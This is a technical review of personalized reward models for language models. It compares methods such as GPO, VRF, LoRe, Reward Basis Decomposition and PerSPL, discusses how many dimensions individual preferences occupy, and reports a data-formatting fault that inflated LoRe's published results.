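Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on opinion surveys, where a group's score for an answer is the share of its members who chose it. With 15 or 20 examples from a new group, GPO matched the group's answers better than the next-best method by an average of 7.1% for US demographic groups and 8.4% for countries. They also tested it on individuals, using 12 answers from each person to predict another 18, with 100 participants from each of 15 surveys. GPO was the most accurate of the methods they compared across the 15 surveys.

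All the groups had answered the same questions, so the average answer of the training groups would have been an obvious baseline for predicting a new group's answers. Zhao and colleagues didn't include it, although they give an example in which GPO's predictions follow the differences between six groups. In Cai and colleagues' test on PRISM, GPO only matched the population model.

### Hypothesis reweighting

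*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adapts to new users without training on any record of who made each choice. The method attaches 100 small output layers, called heads, to one backbone and trains them all on the same pooled comparisons. Each head includes a fixed random network, which keeps the heads from converging on the same function. The heads all fit the training data but disagree on other responses, so a user's choices can show which heads to trust for that user.

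If head $k$ gets $E_k$ of the user's comparisons wrong, its weight is

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-E_k}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j}}.$$

With no comparisons, all heads have equal weight, and each error cuts a head's weight relative to the others by 63%. If three heads make 0, 1 and 3 errors, their weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. This weighting is a form of Bayes' rule that uses the number of errors in place of the usual log-likelihood. Weighting by log-likelihood did worse in three tests because one confident mistake can almost eliminate an otherwise good head.

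Lee, Williams and colleagues compare the model before and after adaptation. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, for two backbone sizes.

| Model | 2B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| Reweighted with 1 example | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| 5 examples | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| 10 examples | 89.7 | 95.0 |
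| Best weights, chosen using the test answers | 93.1 | 97.2 |

A single example made the smaller model worse, but ten examples improved it by 2.6 points and the larger model by 1 point. In a separate test of choosing among Reddit summaries, the win rate fell from 61.4% with equal weights to 60.0% after one example, then rose to 63.5% after 16.

However, the targets on RewardBench are kinds of question, such as requests a model should refuse, not people. Ten examples may do little more than identify the kind of question. The results therefore don't contradict Barreto and colleagues' finding that pooled training misses the features on which people differ.

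Reweighting the heads also can't capture a preference that no mixture of them represents. For harmlessness, reweighting raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while fine-tuning on a full harmlessness training set reached 73.3%.

### User weights with uncertainty

The VRF method of Lee, Kweon and colleagues infers a distribution over each user's tastes instead of a single estimate. Its encoder turns each comparison $j$ into a normal distribution with mean $m_j$ and variance $v_j$ in each of 64 dimensions. The distribution for the user has

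$$m_u=\frac{\sum_j m_j/v_j}{\sum_j 1/v_j},\qquad v_u=\frac{1}{\sum_j 1/v_j}.$$

In one dimension, combining a clear comparison (mean 1, variance 0.5) with a vague one (mean 3, variance 2) gives a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.4. A plain average of the means would be 2.

The variance formula does not depend on whether the comparisons agree. Two comparisons with means of −2 and 2 and variances of 1 give a combined mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, so even contradictory choices reduce the model's uncertainty. Its uncertainty about such a user stays high only if the encoder assigns a large variance to each comparison.

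In the next step, the user's shares depend on the user's distance from basis functions learned from users seen in training. For example, if the squared distances to two functions are 0.5 and 1.5, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27 with the simplest scaling. Even a user with only one comparison gets a mixture of taste patterns found in the population during training.

VRF also discounts predictions on which the user's basis functions disagree. If function $k$ has share $w_k$ and favours the first response by $\Delta_k$, the average gap is $\bar\Delta=\sum_k w_k\Delta_k$, the variance is $s_\Delta^2=\sum_k w_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)^2$, and the predicted probability is

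$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi s_\Delta^2/8}}\right).$$

Two functions with equal shares and gaps of 4 and −2 have an average gap of 1 and a variance of 9, so the probability is 62%. If both gaps were 1, it would be 73%. The discount never changes which response scores higher, so it affects accuracy only through training, where it gives uncertain comparisons less influence. It can also bring predicted probabilities closer to actual frequencies. On PRISM, the average difference between them was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the population model, but there was no such improvement on Reddit with 150 comparisons per labeller.

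VRF was about 1 to 2 points more accurate than a population model for unseen users on PRISM and Reddit. LoRe (59.7%) and VPL (58.8%), by contrast, were less accurate than the population model (60.2%) on PRISM. VRF was the most accurate method throughout the range of one to nine comparisons per user, and its lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when each user had only one comparison.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among eight responses, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. They report each method's win rate against the population model's choice only relative to the lowest rate, so readers can rank the personalised methods but can't tell how often any of them beat the population model.

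### A starting point is a kind of prior

MRM has no explicit prior, yet its starting weights do much the same job as one. Take the simple case from the conjoint models, where $n$ observations of one taste have average $\bar y$ and noise variance $s^2$. One gradient step from $w_0$ gives

$$w_1=w_0+\frac{an}{s^2}\,(\bar y-w_0).$$

The shrinkage estimate also lies partway between a shared value and the user's own average. If $w_0$ is the population mean and the step size is right, the two estimates are identical.

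The right step size depends on the amount of data. With a noise variance of 4 and a between-person variance of 1, the shrinkage formula moves the estimate 20% of the way from the starting point to the personal average after one observation, as does a step of size 0.8. After four observations, the formula moves it 50% of the way, but a step of the same size moves it 80%. After 36, the step moves it about seven times the full distance. Averaging the loss over observations prevents this overshoot, but the step then always moves the estimate 20% of the way, regardless of the amount of data. A prior adjusts for the amount of data automatically, while a developer who relies on a starting point has to tune the step size or the number of steps.

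A prior can also represent several clusters of users, whereas MRM has a single starting point. VRF's prior is a mixture with one component for each basis function. When Lee, Kweon and colleagues replaced it with a single standard normal distribution, accuracy for unseen PersonalLLM users fell from 95.1% to 91.4%. Removing the prior lowered accuracy less, to 93.5%. On PRISM and Reddit, either change lowered accuracy by between 0.8 and 2.1 points.

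### Separating adaptation from a better shared model

Write $A_n$ for a model's accuracy on unseen users after $n$ comparisons from each, $A_0$ for the accuracy of the same model before adaptation, and $A_{\text{pop}}$ for that of a separately trained population model. Then

$$A_n-A_{\text{pop}}=(A_n-A_0)+(A_0-A_{\text{pop}}).$$

In the hypothesis-reweighting test, the smaller backbone gained a total of 1.3 points after ten examples. Replacing the original model with 100 equally weighted heads lowered performance by 1.3 points, and adaptation then raised it by 2.6. Only the 2.6-point rise measures adaptation, because a method could show the same total gain without adapting at all.

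*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) measures how adaptation changes the accuracy of several models that mix specialised reward functions, using five simulated PersonalLLM users with 50 comparisons each. The paper's own model improved the most, but two others became less accurate. Hypothesis reweighting did better than those two. A single reward model already averaged 92.4% accuracy on these users.

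| Method | Population model tested | Same model tested before adaptation | Adapts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | No | No | Groups and survey respondents |
| Hypothesis reweighting | Yes | Yes | Mostly kinds of question |
| *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* | Yes | Yes | Simulated users |
| MRM | Yes | No | Real people |
| VRF | Yes | No | Real and simulated people |

The results therefore show that MRM and VRF beat population models on real people, but not how much of the gain comes from adapting to each person. For MRM, scoring unseen users with the starting weights would give the missing figure. Some methods have no obvious $A_0$. *PerSPL* (2026), for example, needs some labelled comparisons from each user before it can personalise.

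Even a clear rise from $A_0$ to $A_n$ could occur without the model learning a person's taste, because past comparisons also reveal which topics the person asks about. Wang and colleagues found that adding a user's past comparisons to the prompt raised a reward model's accuracy on one training set from 48% to 97%. Swapping the labels in the prompt changed few predictions, so much of that gain probably did not come from learning the user's taste.

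## How many dimensions individual preferences occupy

A factorized reward model needs a value for $K$, the number of basis reward functions, and a larger $K$ means more questions for each new user. The right value depends on how people differ. Let $\bar w$ be the average of all users' weights, so that $\bar w^\top\phi$ is the reward everyone shares. User $u$ departs from it by $w_u-\bar w$, and the number of independent directions in these departures is the rank of their covariance matrix,

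$$C=\mathbb{E}_u\big[(w_u-\bar w)(w_u-\bar w)^\top\big].$$

If everyone has the same weights, the rank is zero, no matter how many qualities the shared reward includes. If people differ only in how much detail they like, the rank is one.

Researchers often assume that individual preferences occupy only a few dimensions. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) builds this assumption into its model of users, and Shenfeld and colleagues support it by citing a five-factor model of musical taste. The number of dimensions is hard to measure because each user's weights on these dimensions are hidden and the data contain only choices between particular responses.

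### One table, four answers

Suppose four users judge the same three pairs of responses, and we know each user's reward gap for each pair exactly. A positive gap means the user prefers the first response.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| User 2 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| User 3 | −2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| User 4 | −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The average gap is 1 for every pair, and subtracting it leaves deviations of ±3, ±1.5 and ±0.5. A user's deviation on one pair is unrelated to their deviations on the others, so singular value decomposition gives three separate patterns. Their singular values, 6, 3 and 1, are the table's spectrum.

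All three values are above zero, so the rank is 3. In real data, noise makes every singular value positive, and counting them would always give the largest possible answer. One remedy is to look for an elbow, the point where the values stop falling steeply. Another is the effective rank, which gives weak directions less weight. It turns the singular values $s_k$ into shares $p_k=s_k/\sum_j s_j$ and takes the exponential of their entropy,

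$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

Five equal singular values give an effective rank of 5. Here the singular values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of their sum, which gives an effective rank of 2.45. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, is 46/36, or 1.28.

A rank sweep estimates the number of dimensions without using the spectrum. Researchers fit models with more basis functions until accuracy on held-out choices stops rising. If these four users always pick the response with the higher reward, the shared part alone predicts 8 of their 12 choices. Adding the strongest direction raises this to 10, and adding the next raises it to 12. The weakest direction changes the size of some reward gaps but never their sign, so the sweep stops at two directions.

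The methods can agree on the number of dimensions when the data are good. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) applied them to the scores of 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks. Prediction error was lowest at rank 2, and the spectra of fully observed parts of the table also suggested two dimensions. Preference comparisons are noisier than benchmark scores, because each comparison is a single choice and each score averages the results of many questions.

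### Six, 32 and four

The most direct estimate for language-model users is PReF's six dimensions on PRISM, a number on which the rank sweep and the elbow in the spectrum agreed. But GPT-4o simulated the choices from participants' profiles, and another language model created the response pairs by rewriting each response to suit a randomly chosen participant. The six dimensions may therefore describe how two language models interpret a profile, which includes eight ratings of qualities such as creativity and safety. PReF also didn't subtract each pair's average from the table of ones and zeros that recorded the choices, so one of the six dimensions probably represents what everyone likes.

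The experimenters built the simulated users in PReF's other dataset from seven opposing pairs of traits, so they chose the number of dimensions. Finding about seven dimensions there would confirm that the method works, but would not show how many dimensions real people's preferences occupy.

Barreto and colleagues also knew in advance how many dimensions their users' preferences occupied, because they simulated the users. The users' weights on the 13 planted features are +1 or −1, with an average of 0.4. Subtracting the average leaves 13 independent directions, each with variance 0.84. Yet the model stayed accurate on more varied tastes only when it learned at least 32 functions.

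The model probably needs the extra functions because it has to learn the features from text. Some features, such as response length, are easy to compute, while others depend on grammar or on whether a word is an antonym of one in the prompt. A learned function may capture part of one feature mixed with part of another, and further functions can correct the errors. A network can therefore need many more functions than there are ways in which people differ.

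Eldagla and colleagues found that accuracy stopped rising at four shared reward functions, even though their simulated users had tastes for ten concepts. Those concepts overlap in the frozen features that the model used. The users' choices came from the same features, so the model had nothing to learn about the text.

They measured this overlap for an earlier list of 11 concepts, including confidence, helpfulness and safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote pairs of responses that differed in one concept at a time, and each concept's direction was the average difference between the reward model's features for the two responses. The 11 directions had an effective rank of only 3.48, and the directions for five concepts related to quality had one of 1.54. The directions for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Two directions of equal length with that cosine have an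 effective rank of 1.36.

This calculation measures how well one reward model's features separate 11 concepts, and it uses no data on users' choices. The result depends on which concepts are listed. When Eldagla and colleagues kept only one of the quality concepts and added six style concepts, the effective rank of the new list of 12 was 5.19. The result also depends on which language model writes the examples. For six concepts, they compared directions based on text from two language models, and the average cosine was 0.67. For repetition it was −0.25, so the two directions were partly opposed.

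The overlap still matters for per-user models. Suppose one user cares about safety but not about values, and another has the reverse preference. They differ only along a direction in which these features barely vary, so a model built on the features would need many comparisons to tell the two users apart.

### Decomposing recorded choices

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it to 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. For each comparison, they subtracted the backbone's features for the rejected response from those for the chosen one to get a vector $z$. They used the principal components of these vectors as basis reward functions.

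A backbone with 2,048 features has 2,048 components, but few were useful. In tests on qualities such as humour and scientific rigour, most of the best-performing components were among the first 40, and accuracy stopped improving at about 100 components.

These numbers do not measure how people differ. The data had no record of who made each choice, and the components hardly depend on the choices at all. They come from the average of $zz^\top$, and reversing a choice turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves the product unchanged:

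$$(-z)(-z)^\top=zz^\top.$$

The choices affect the components only through the average of $z$, which the method subtracts first, so the components describe how the two responses in a pair tend to differ. In one test with the smaller backbone, Luo and colleagues used five examples of each quality to weight 100 components, and accuracy averaged 90.0%. A single reward function reached 71.4% and the better of two sets of 100 random directions reached 84.8%, so most of the gain over the single function came from having many directions to choose from.

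Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) did use the choices in *What's In My Human Feedback?* They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a text with a short list of active features that people can often name, and looked for features that predict which response people choose. In seven datasets, a small number of these features accounted for most of the preference signal that a model can predict. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reported five to ten such features for six datasets. One example is a preference for several paragraphs with headers.

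However, this signal mostly reflects preferences that users share. A population model that uses ten concepts is still a single reward function, and if everyone weighted the concepts the same way, the differences between users would have rank zero. People might plausibly disagree about any of these concepts, but pooled choices can't show how many they actually disagree about.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated differences between people's preferences directly, using 115,396 votes on Chatbot Arena. Its model is close to the hierarchical choice models of the 1990s. Users can differ in how much they value 13 features of a response (such as length, headers and tone), three attributes of the language model, and accuracy. They differed most over links, emoji and tables.

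That makes 17 tastes, but they may occupy fewer than 17 dimensions, because their independence is assumed rather than estimated. In Allenby and colleagues' credit-card study, the tastes for an out-of-state bank and a low fee varied together so strongly that a single direction accounted for 82% of their joint variation. If the covariance had been fixed at zero, they would have looked like two equally important dimensions.

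The ranking of tastes also depends on the units. A user's taste for links is the effect of including a link, while their taste for length is the effect of one standard deviation of length. Only 4% of responses contain a link, so the difference in links between two unrelated responses has a variance of 0.077, compared with 2 for the difference in length. If people differed equally in the two tastes, length would contribute about 26 times as much to the disagreement in their choices.

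The model also averages over the distribution of tastes separately for each vote, without linking votes by the same person, so it can only estimate differences between people indirectly. If accuracy predicts votes less well when only one of the responses has emoji, the model fits this as a split between users who like emoji and users who dislike them. But a similar pattern would appear if voters were less consistent on such pairs.

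### What the responses allow people to show

On pair $j$, user $u$'s reward gap differs from the average by $(w_u-\bar w)^\top\Delta_j$, where $\Delta_j$ is the difference between the two responses' basis scores. The spectrum therefore reflects variation in both the responses and the users. Suppose users vary equally and independently in their taste for detail and warmth, but response pairs differ three times as much in detail as in warmth. The singular values are then in the ratio 3 to 1, and the effective rank is 1.75 instead of 2. With the same users, the effective rank falls to 1.15 if the pairs differ 30 times as much in detail.

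The Community Alignment study by Zhang and colleagues compared the range of people's preferences with the range of responses that language models produce. The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries. The questions concerned two dimensions that political scientists had derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. For each prompt, participants chose from two responses at opposite ends of one dimension, a balanced response and an ordinary one from Llama. The researchers scored the two ends 0 and 1 and the balanced response 0.5, then averaged each person's scores, leaving out choices of the ordinary response.

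People's scores spread over all four quadrants, mostly near the middle. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell in the secular and self-expressive quadrant. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions.

Chance accounts for some of the spread among people. Each participant saw 20 prompts, with about seven for each of these two dimensions. Someone who picked among the three scored responses at random would average about 0.5 on each dimension, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The models' averages cover all the prompts, so they vary less by chance, and chance cannot explain why they cluster in one quadrant.

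Zhang and colleagues tested how much the narrow range of responses matters for learning. They took the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose the response closest to a given value, such as tradition. They then adapted a language model to these choices using four methods, including DPO. With responses sampled in the ordinary way, the fine-tuned models barely beat the original at expressing the value, even when the responses came from 21 different models. When a single model wrote four deliberately diverse responses to each prompt, the fine-tuned models beat the original about 70–90% of the time. The judge was the same throughout, so the difference came from the responses.

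This is strong evidence that a preference dataset can hide a dimension on which people differ. It doesn't show how many such dimensions there are, because the researchers chose these two in advance. A rank measured on ordinary model responses is best read as the number of differences those responses reveal.

### Weak tastes and short histories

Noise hides weak dimensions even when the responses are varied. Suppose $U$ users and $M$ pairs of responses form a table with $n$ recorded choices, coded as +1 and −1, and zeros everywhere else. By a standard result on random matrices, a pattern stands out from the noise in the spectrum only if it accounts for more than about

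$$\frac{\sqrt{UM}}{n}$$

of the variation in choices. PReF's version of PRISM had 1,500 users, 2,262 prompts with one pair each and about 110,000 choices, which fill only 3% of the table. The threshold is therefore about 1.7%. Twenty independent tastes that each accounted for 1% would together explain a fifth of the variation, and none of them would be visible.

Rank sweeps miss weak tastes for a related reason. In the simple conjoint case, a taste varies between people with variance $\tau^2$ and each observation has noise variance $s^2$. Using the population average for everyone gives an expected squared error of $\tau^2$. Estimating each person's taste from $n$ observations, without shrinkage, gives an expected squared error of $s^2/n$, so the extra dimension improves predictions only if $n$ is greater than $s^2/\tau^2$. With a noise variance of 4 and a between-person variance of 0.04,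 that takes more than 100 observations per person. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Shrinkage would prevent the loss of accuracy, but modelling such a weak taste would still improve predictions only slightly.

The PReF sweep gave each new user 40 comparisons, so its result partly reflects how many weights can be estimated from 40 comparisons. Models in the Netflix contest used much longer vectors, and each customer had supplied far more ratings. Tastes in films may be more varied than tastes in chatbot responses, but the longer rating histories also made it possible to estimate more dimensions. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that accuracy did not rise with rank, which could mean either that people hardly differ in their choices or that they differ in many ways, each too weak to estimate.

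## Whether per-user models beat population models on real people, 2025 to 2026

Simulated users have whatever tastes experimenters give them, so only recorded human choices can show whether real people's tastes differ predictably enough to make a per-user model worthwhile. LoRe's results from April 2025 were the strongest early evidence that they do. The table gives the pairwise accuracies Bose and colleagues reported, in per cent, for seen users and then unseen users. In the Reddit data, each seen labeller supplied 100 or 150 comparisons and each unseen labeller supplied 50.

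| Model | Reddit, 100 | Reddit, 150 | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 56.3 / 57.3 | 56.3 / 57.3 | 58.8 / 57.3 |
| Population model | 60.0 / 60.0 | 63.2 / 64.3 | 64.0 / 61.0 |
| VPL | 63.6 / 62.1 | 63.4 / 62.7 | 64.6 / 58.2 |
| PAL | 64.1 / 64.9 | 64.4 / 63.8 | 70.8 / 59.0 |
| LoRe | 65.0 / 66.2 | 66.2 / 66.7 | 71.0 / 71.0 |

On Reddit, LoRe beat the population model on unseen users by 6.2 points with 100 training comparisons per seen labeller, but by only 2.4 points with 150. The extra data raised the population model's accuracy by 4.3 points and LoRe's by 0.5. The smaller training set had only 2,000 comparisons, from 20 labellers, to fit the population model's 4,096 weights. Much of the 6.2-point lead therefore seems to come from an undertrained population model.

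On PRISM, LoRe beat the population model by 10 points on people who were not in its training data, using an average of fewer than four comparisons from each. By contrast, in a simulation by Barreto and colleagues, a per-user model with five comparisons from each new user was still worse than a population model.

### How much room the data leave

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) define the room for personalisation as the gap between a population model's accuracy and a person's own consistency. They compared eight methods on three datasets, using Llama 2 7B, and measured how much the users in each dataset disagreed.

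| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs with at least 30% dissenting | Choices that match the majority, by user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The P-SOUPS users have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so they disagree on almost every pair of responses. The Reddit labellers matched the majority in at least 81% of their choices. Dong and colleagues doubt that people are more than 90% consistent, which would limit the gain from personalisation to between 3 and 9 percentage points. The possible gain may be larger, because the majority includes the labeller's own vote, which raises the match rate. If five people judged a pair by flipping coins, each would still match the majority 69% of the time.

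On the Reddit summaries, all the methods performed about equally well except one, which put the labeller's three most relevant past choices in the prompt and performed close to chance. Even training a separate reward model for each labeller had no clear advantage over the population model. But in 2024, Park and colleagues used a newer backbone and found a significant gain on the five most active Reddit labellers, so there may be a small benefit that this comparison was too coarse to detect.

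Personalisation mattered far more on the simulated datasets, where the methods differed by up to 36%. A reward-model version of P-RLHF did best, beating separate models for each user by up to 6%. The population model failed to capture the preferences of one PersonalLLM user, who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model captured them, but the P-RLHF version only partly did. For new PersonalLLM users, GPO used between 30 and 300 comparisons and came close to the accuracy of a separate model trained on far more data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the population model.

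When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a general reward model on one user's choices from the simulated datasets, its accuracy on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%, but it hardly changed when they used the Reddit data.

Ryan and colleagues tested models on real people's choices, keeping only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly, which should put a population model at a disadvantage. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, GPO, VPL and PAL nevertheless all scored at least 6 points below the fine-tuned population model on both Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The population model's training data included the test users' earlier comparisons, but without information about who had made them. However, judges may disagree about a pair because the responses are equally good, so the filter does not necessarily select pairs on which people's tastes differ.

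### The fault in LoRe's released code

In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce LoRe's accuracies. They traced the problem to the code that prepares the comparisons. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the reward model received the rejected text wrapped in square brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the chosen response from the punctuation alone. All of LoRe's basis functions had converged on the direction that separated the two formats.

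Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses in the same way and removed 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because they had no rejected response. LoRe's held-out accuracy then fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They also corrected an optional penalty in LoRe that is supposed to keep the basis functions close to the pretrained model's reward direction. The code had used a column from an internal layer instead of that direction.

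The fall from 98% to 59% almost certainly refers to PRISM. The appendix that reports it does not name the dataset, but Eldagla and colleagues mention elsewhere that they had to reprocess PRISM because of the formatting fault. Bose and colleagues released separate preparation scripts for PRISM, Reddit and PersonalLLM, so a fault in one need not affect the others. There is no evidence that the Reddit results have the same problem.

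LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM was 71.0%, not 98%. Eldagla and colleagues say that private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates the fault affected the published numbers. Bose and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly.

It is still unclear how the fault could have produced LoRe's published 10-point lead. The brackets mark the rejected response in the same way for every user, so a population model could learn to detect them as easily as LoRe. If the original experiment had contained the fault in this form, both models should have scored close to 98%, but the population model scored 61.0%. The published lead is therefore unreliable. In two later PRISM tests, by the developers of Meta Reward Modeling and VRF, LoRe scored 1.1 and 0.5 points lower, respectively, than a population model on unseen users.

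### Deleting the individual part

Eldagla and colleagues designed their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to measure directly how much the individual weights contribute. It splits each user's weights into a shared part $\bar w$ and a personal deviation $\delta_u$:

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u).$$

The features $e(x,y)$ come from a frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters, and $V$ turns them into $K$ basis scores. Training fits $V$, $\bar w$ and all the deviations together by minimising

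$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_u\sum_{\Delta\in D_u}\log\sigma\big(\Delta^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u)\big)+\lambda_0\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2.$$

Here $D_u$ contains user $u$'s comparisons, $D$ contains everyone's, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses. The coefficient $\lambda_1$ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the reward of each of the $N$ users towards the population's.

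Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero after training leaves a population model with the same features, training data and tuning. Comparing the per-user model with this one avoids the usual problem of a less carefully trained population model.

The main test used 200 English-language participants from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The pretrained reward model correctly predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and Reward Basis Decomposition about 67%. Deleting the individual part lowered accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across training runs and numbers of basis functions, so essentially all of the roughly 3-point gain came from the shared part.

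Eldagla and colleagues varied the penalty on the deviations, $\lambda_1$, from 16 down to zero in case it was too strong. Even with no penalty, the individual part made no measurable difference. It also made no measurable difference for the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons, or for the 37 with at least 250.

One of the test's data splits had 9,010 held-out comparisons. If deleting the individual part changed 5% of the predictions, the sampling error in the accuracy difference would be about a quarter of a percentage point. The test would probably have detected a modest benefit of one point, but it could easily have missed a benefit of 0.2 points.

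LoRe scored about 3 points below the pretrained reward model on the same data. It clearly overfit, predicting 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones. Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe without its optional regularisation penalty, to match the published objective, but tuned the penalties of their own method. The 6-point gap between the two methods is therefore mostly due to this difference in regularisation.

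To test the model on new users, they trained it on 140 people, froze the shared parts and fitted only a deviation for each of the other 60. The table gives percentage accuracy. The last column includes the standard deviation over three runs.

| Comparisons from each new user | Shared part only | With a fitted deviation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
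| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to new users never helped. With few comparisons, the user-specific deviation mostly fitted noise. For these users, the shared part alone was 2.9 points better than the pretrained model, about the same gain as for the users it was trained on.

In another check, 941 participants were split into two halves, and a population direction was fitted to each. The first half's direction correctly predicted 67.0% of the second half's held-out choices, and the second half's own direction predicted 67.2%, so the two directions were nearly interchangeable.

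On PRISM, as on Community Alignment, a person's own reward direction was about as accurate as a randomly chosen other person's. PRISM has far fewer comparisons per person than Community Alignment, so the PRISM result alone would be weak evidence.

### Planted preferences

The individual part might also have failed because the method cannot detect individual tastes. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested it on 60 simulated users whom they knew to have such tastes. A single direction for everyone predicted 52.2% of choices, and each user's own direction predicted 91.1%. Replacing a user's own direction with another user's lowered accuracy by about 40 points on average.

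In the second test, the researchers planted a preference in the real PRISM features. They picked a direction $v$ in the feature space and removed users' existing preferences along it. They divided the users into two groups and shifted the difference between chosen and rejected responses towards $v$ for one group and towards $-v$ for the other. With about 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 53.9% without a planted preference to 82.7% with one. In a separate comparison on the planted data, users' personal directions scored 87.7%, while a single direction for all users scored 57.3%. The results were similar when $v$ represented confidence or fluency instead of a random direction.

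These tests show that the method can find individual tastes in a dataset like PRISM when those tastes are very strong. The weakest planted shift was half the typical length of the difference between two responses' features. In 4,096 dimensions, the component of that difference along a random direction is typically 1/64 of its length, so even the weakest shift was about 32 times as large as that component. The users also fell into two groups with opposite tastes, which is the easiest structure to recover.

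Eldagla and colleagues leave open whether people have individual preferences. Their method could have missed tastes that are weak or that the frozen features represent poorly, and they tested only two real datasets and one backbone. Even among simulated users, the method matched only about half to the right set of tastes. But the experiment does rule out a large benefit from fitting individual weights to these features, the approach that LoRe, PReF and Meta Reward Modeling use.

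### PerSPL: learning from responses nobody has judged

The best recent evidence for per-user models comes from *PerSPL* (personalized semi-supervised preference learning), published in October 2026. Its reward has the same form as LoRe's, with only two basis functions in the tests on real people, so each user has a single free number. Its new feature is that it also trains on responses that no user has compared, which are easy to collect in large numbers.

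An unjudged response isn't paired with another, so the method has to predict from its score alone whether a user would like it. The usual loss doesn't make this possible, because it only constrains the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but no threshold can separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones, because one rejected response scores 100 and one chosen response scores 1.

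PerSPL adds a penalty on the average score of each pair,

$$\left(\frac{r_u(x,y_c)+r_u(x,y_r)}{2}\right)^2,$$

which is smallest when the two scores are equally far above and below zero. Centred in this way, both pairs in the example score 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of zero separates them correctly.

The method then fits a rising curve for each user, which converts a score into the estimated probability that a response with that score was one the user chose. With a threshold of 80%, it labels an unjudged response as liked if the curve gives more than 80% and as disliked if it gives less than 20%, and ignores the rest. The same response can get different labels for different users. If $c_u$ is the score at which the curve reaches one half, the loss for a response labelled as liked is

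$$-\log\sigma\big(r_u(x,y)-c_u\big),$$

and for a disliked response the difference is reversed. A new model trains from scratch on the real comparisons and these guessed labels together, then produces better guesses for the next round.

The table shows percentage accuracy for unseen users. The Reddit test had 20 seen and 20 unseen labellers, as in LoRe's original test. The Chatbot Arena test had 19 seen and 19 unseen users, with 25 comparisons from each seen user and 12 from each unseen user.

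| Model | Reddit, 100 | Reddit, 150 | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 64.6 | 64.6 | 76.9 |
| Population model | 64.3 | 65.2 | 78.1 |
| VPL | 56.9 | 57.0 | 61.9 |
| PAL | 56.4 | 57.5 | 58.4 |
| GPO | 64.6 | 65.9 | 77.7 |
| LoRe | 68.4 | 67.7 | 78.4 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.8 | 69.6 | 77.2 |
| PerSPL | 70.1 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

PerSPL has the highest accuracy in every column, and beats the population model by 5.8 points on Reddit with 100 comparisons and by 2.9 on Chatbot Arena. The low scores for VPL and PAL are not a fair measure of those methods, because they ran on GPT-2 and OPT-350M, the small language models in their released code, while all the others used features from a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model. When Bose and colleagues gave VPL and PAL the same features, both beat the population model on Reddit with 100 comparisons.

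The Chatbot Arena test is small, with 571 held-out comparisons from 38 people, and the five runs differ in which of these people count as seen. Over seen and unseen users together, PerSPL leads the population model by 2.8 points, or about 16 comparisons. *PerSPL* gives a 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.3 points for its lead over LoRe on unseen users. This interval covers only the variation between runs, so the result could be different with another 38 people.

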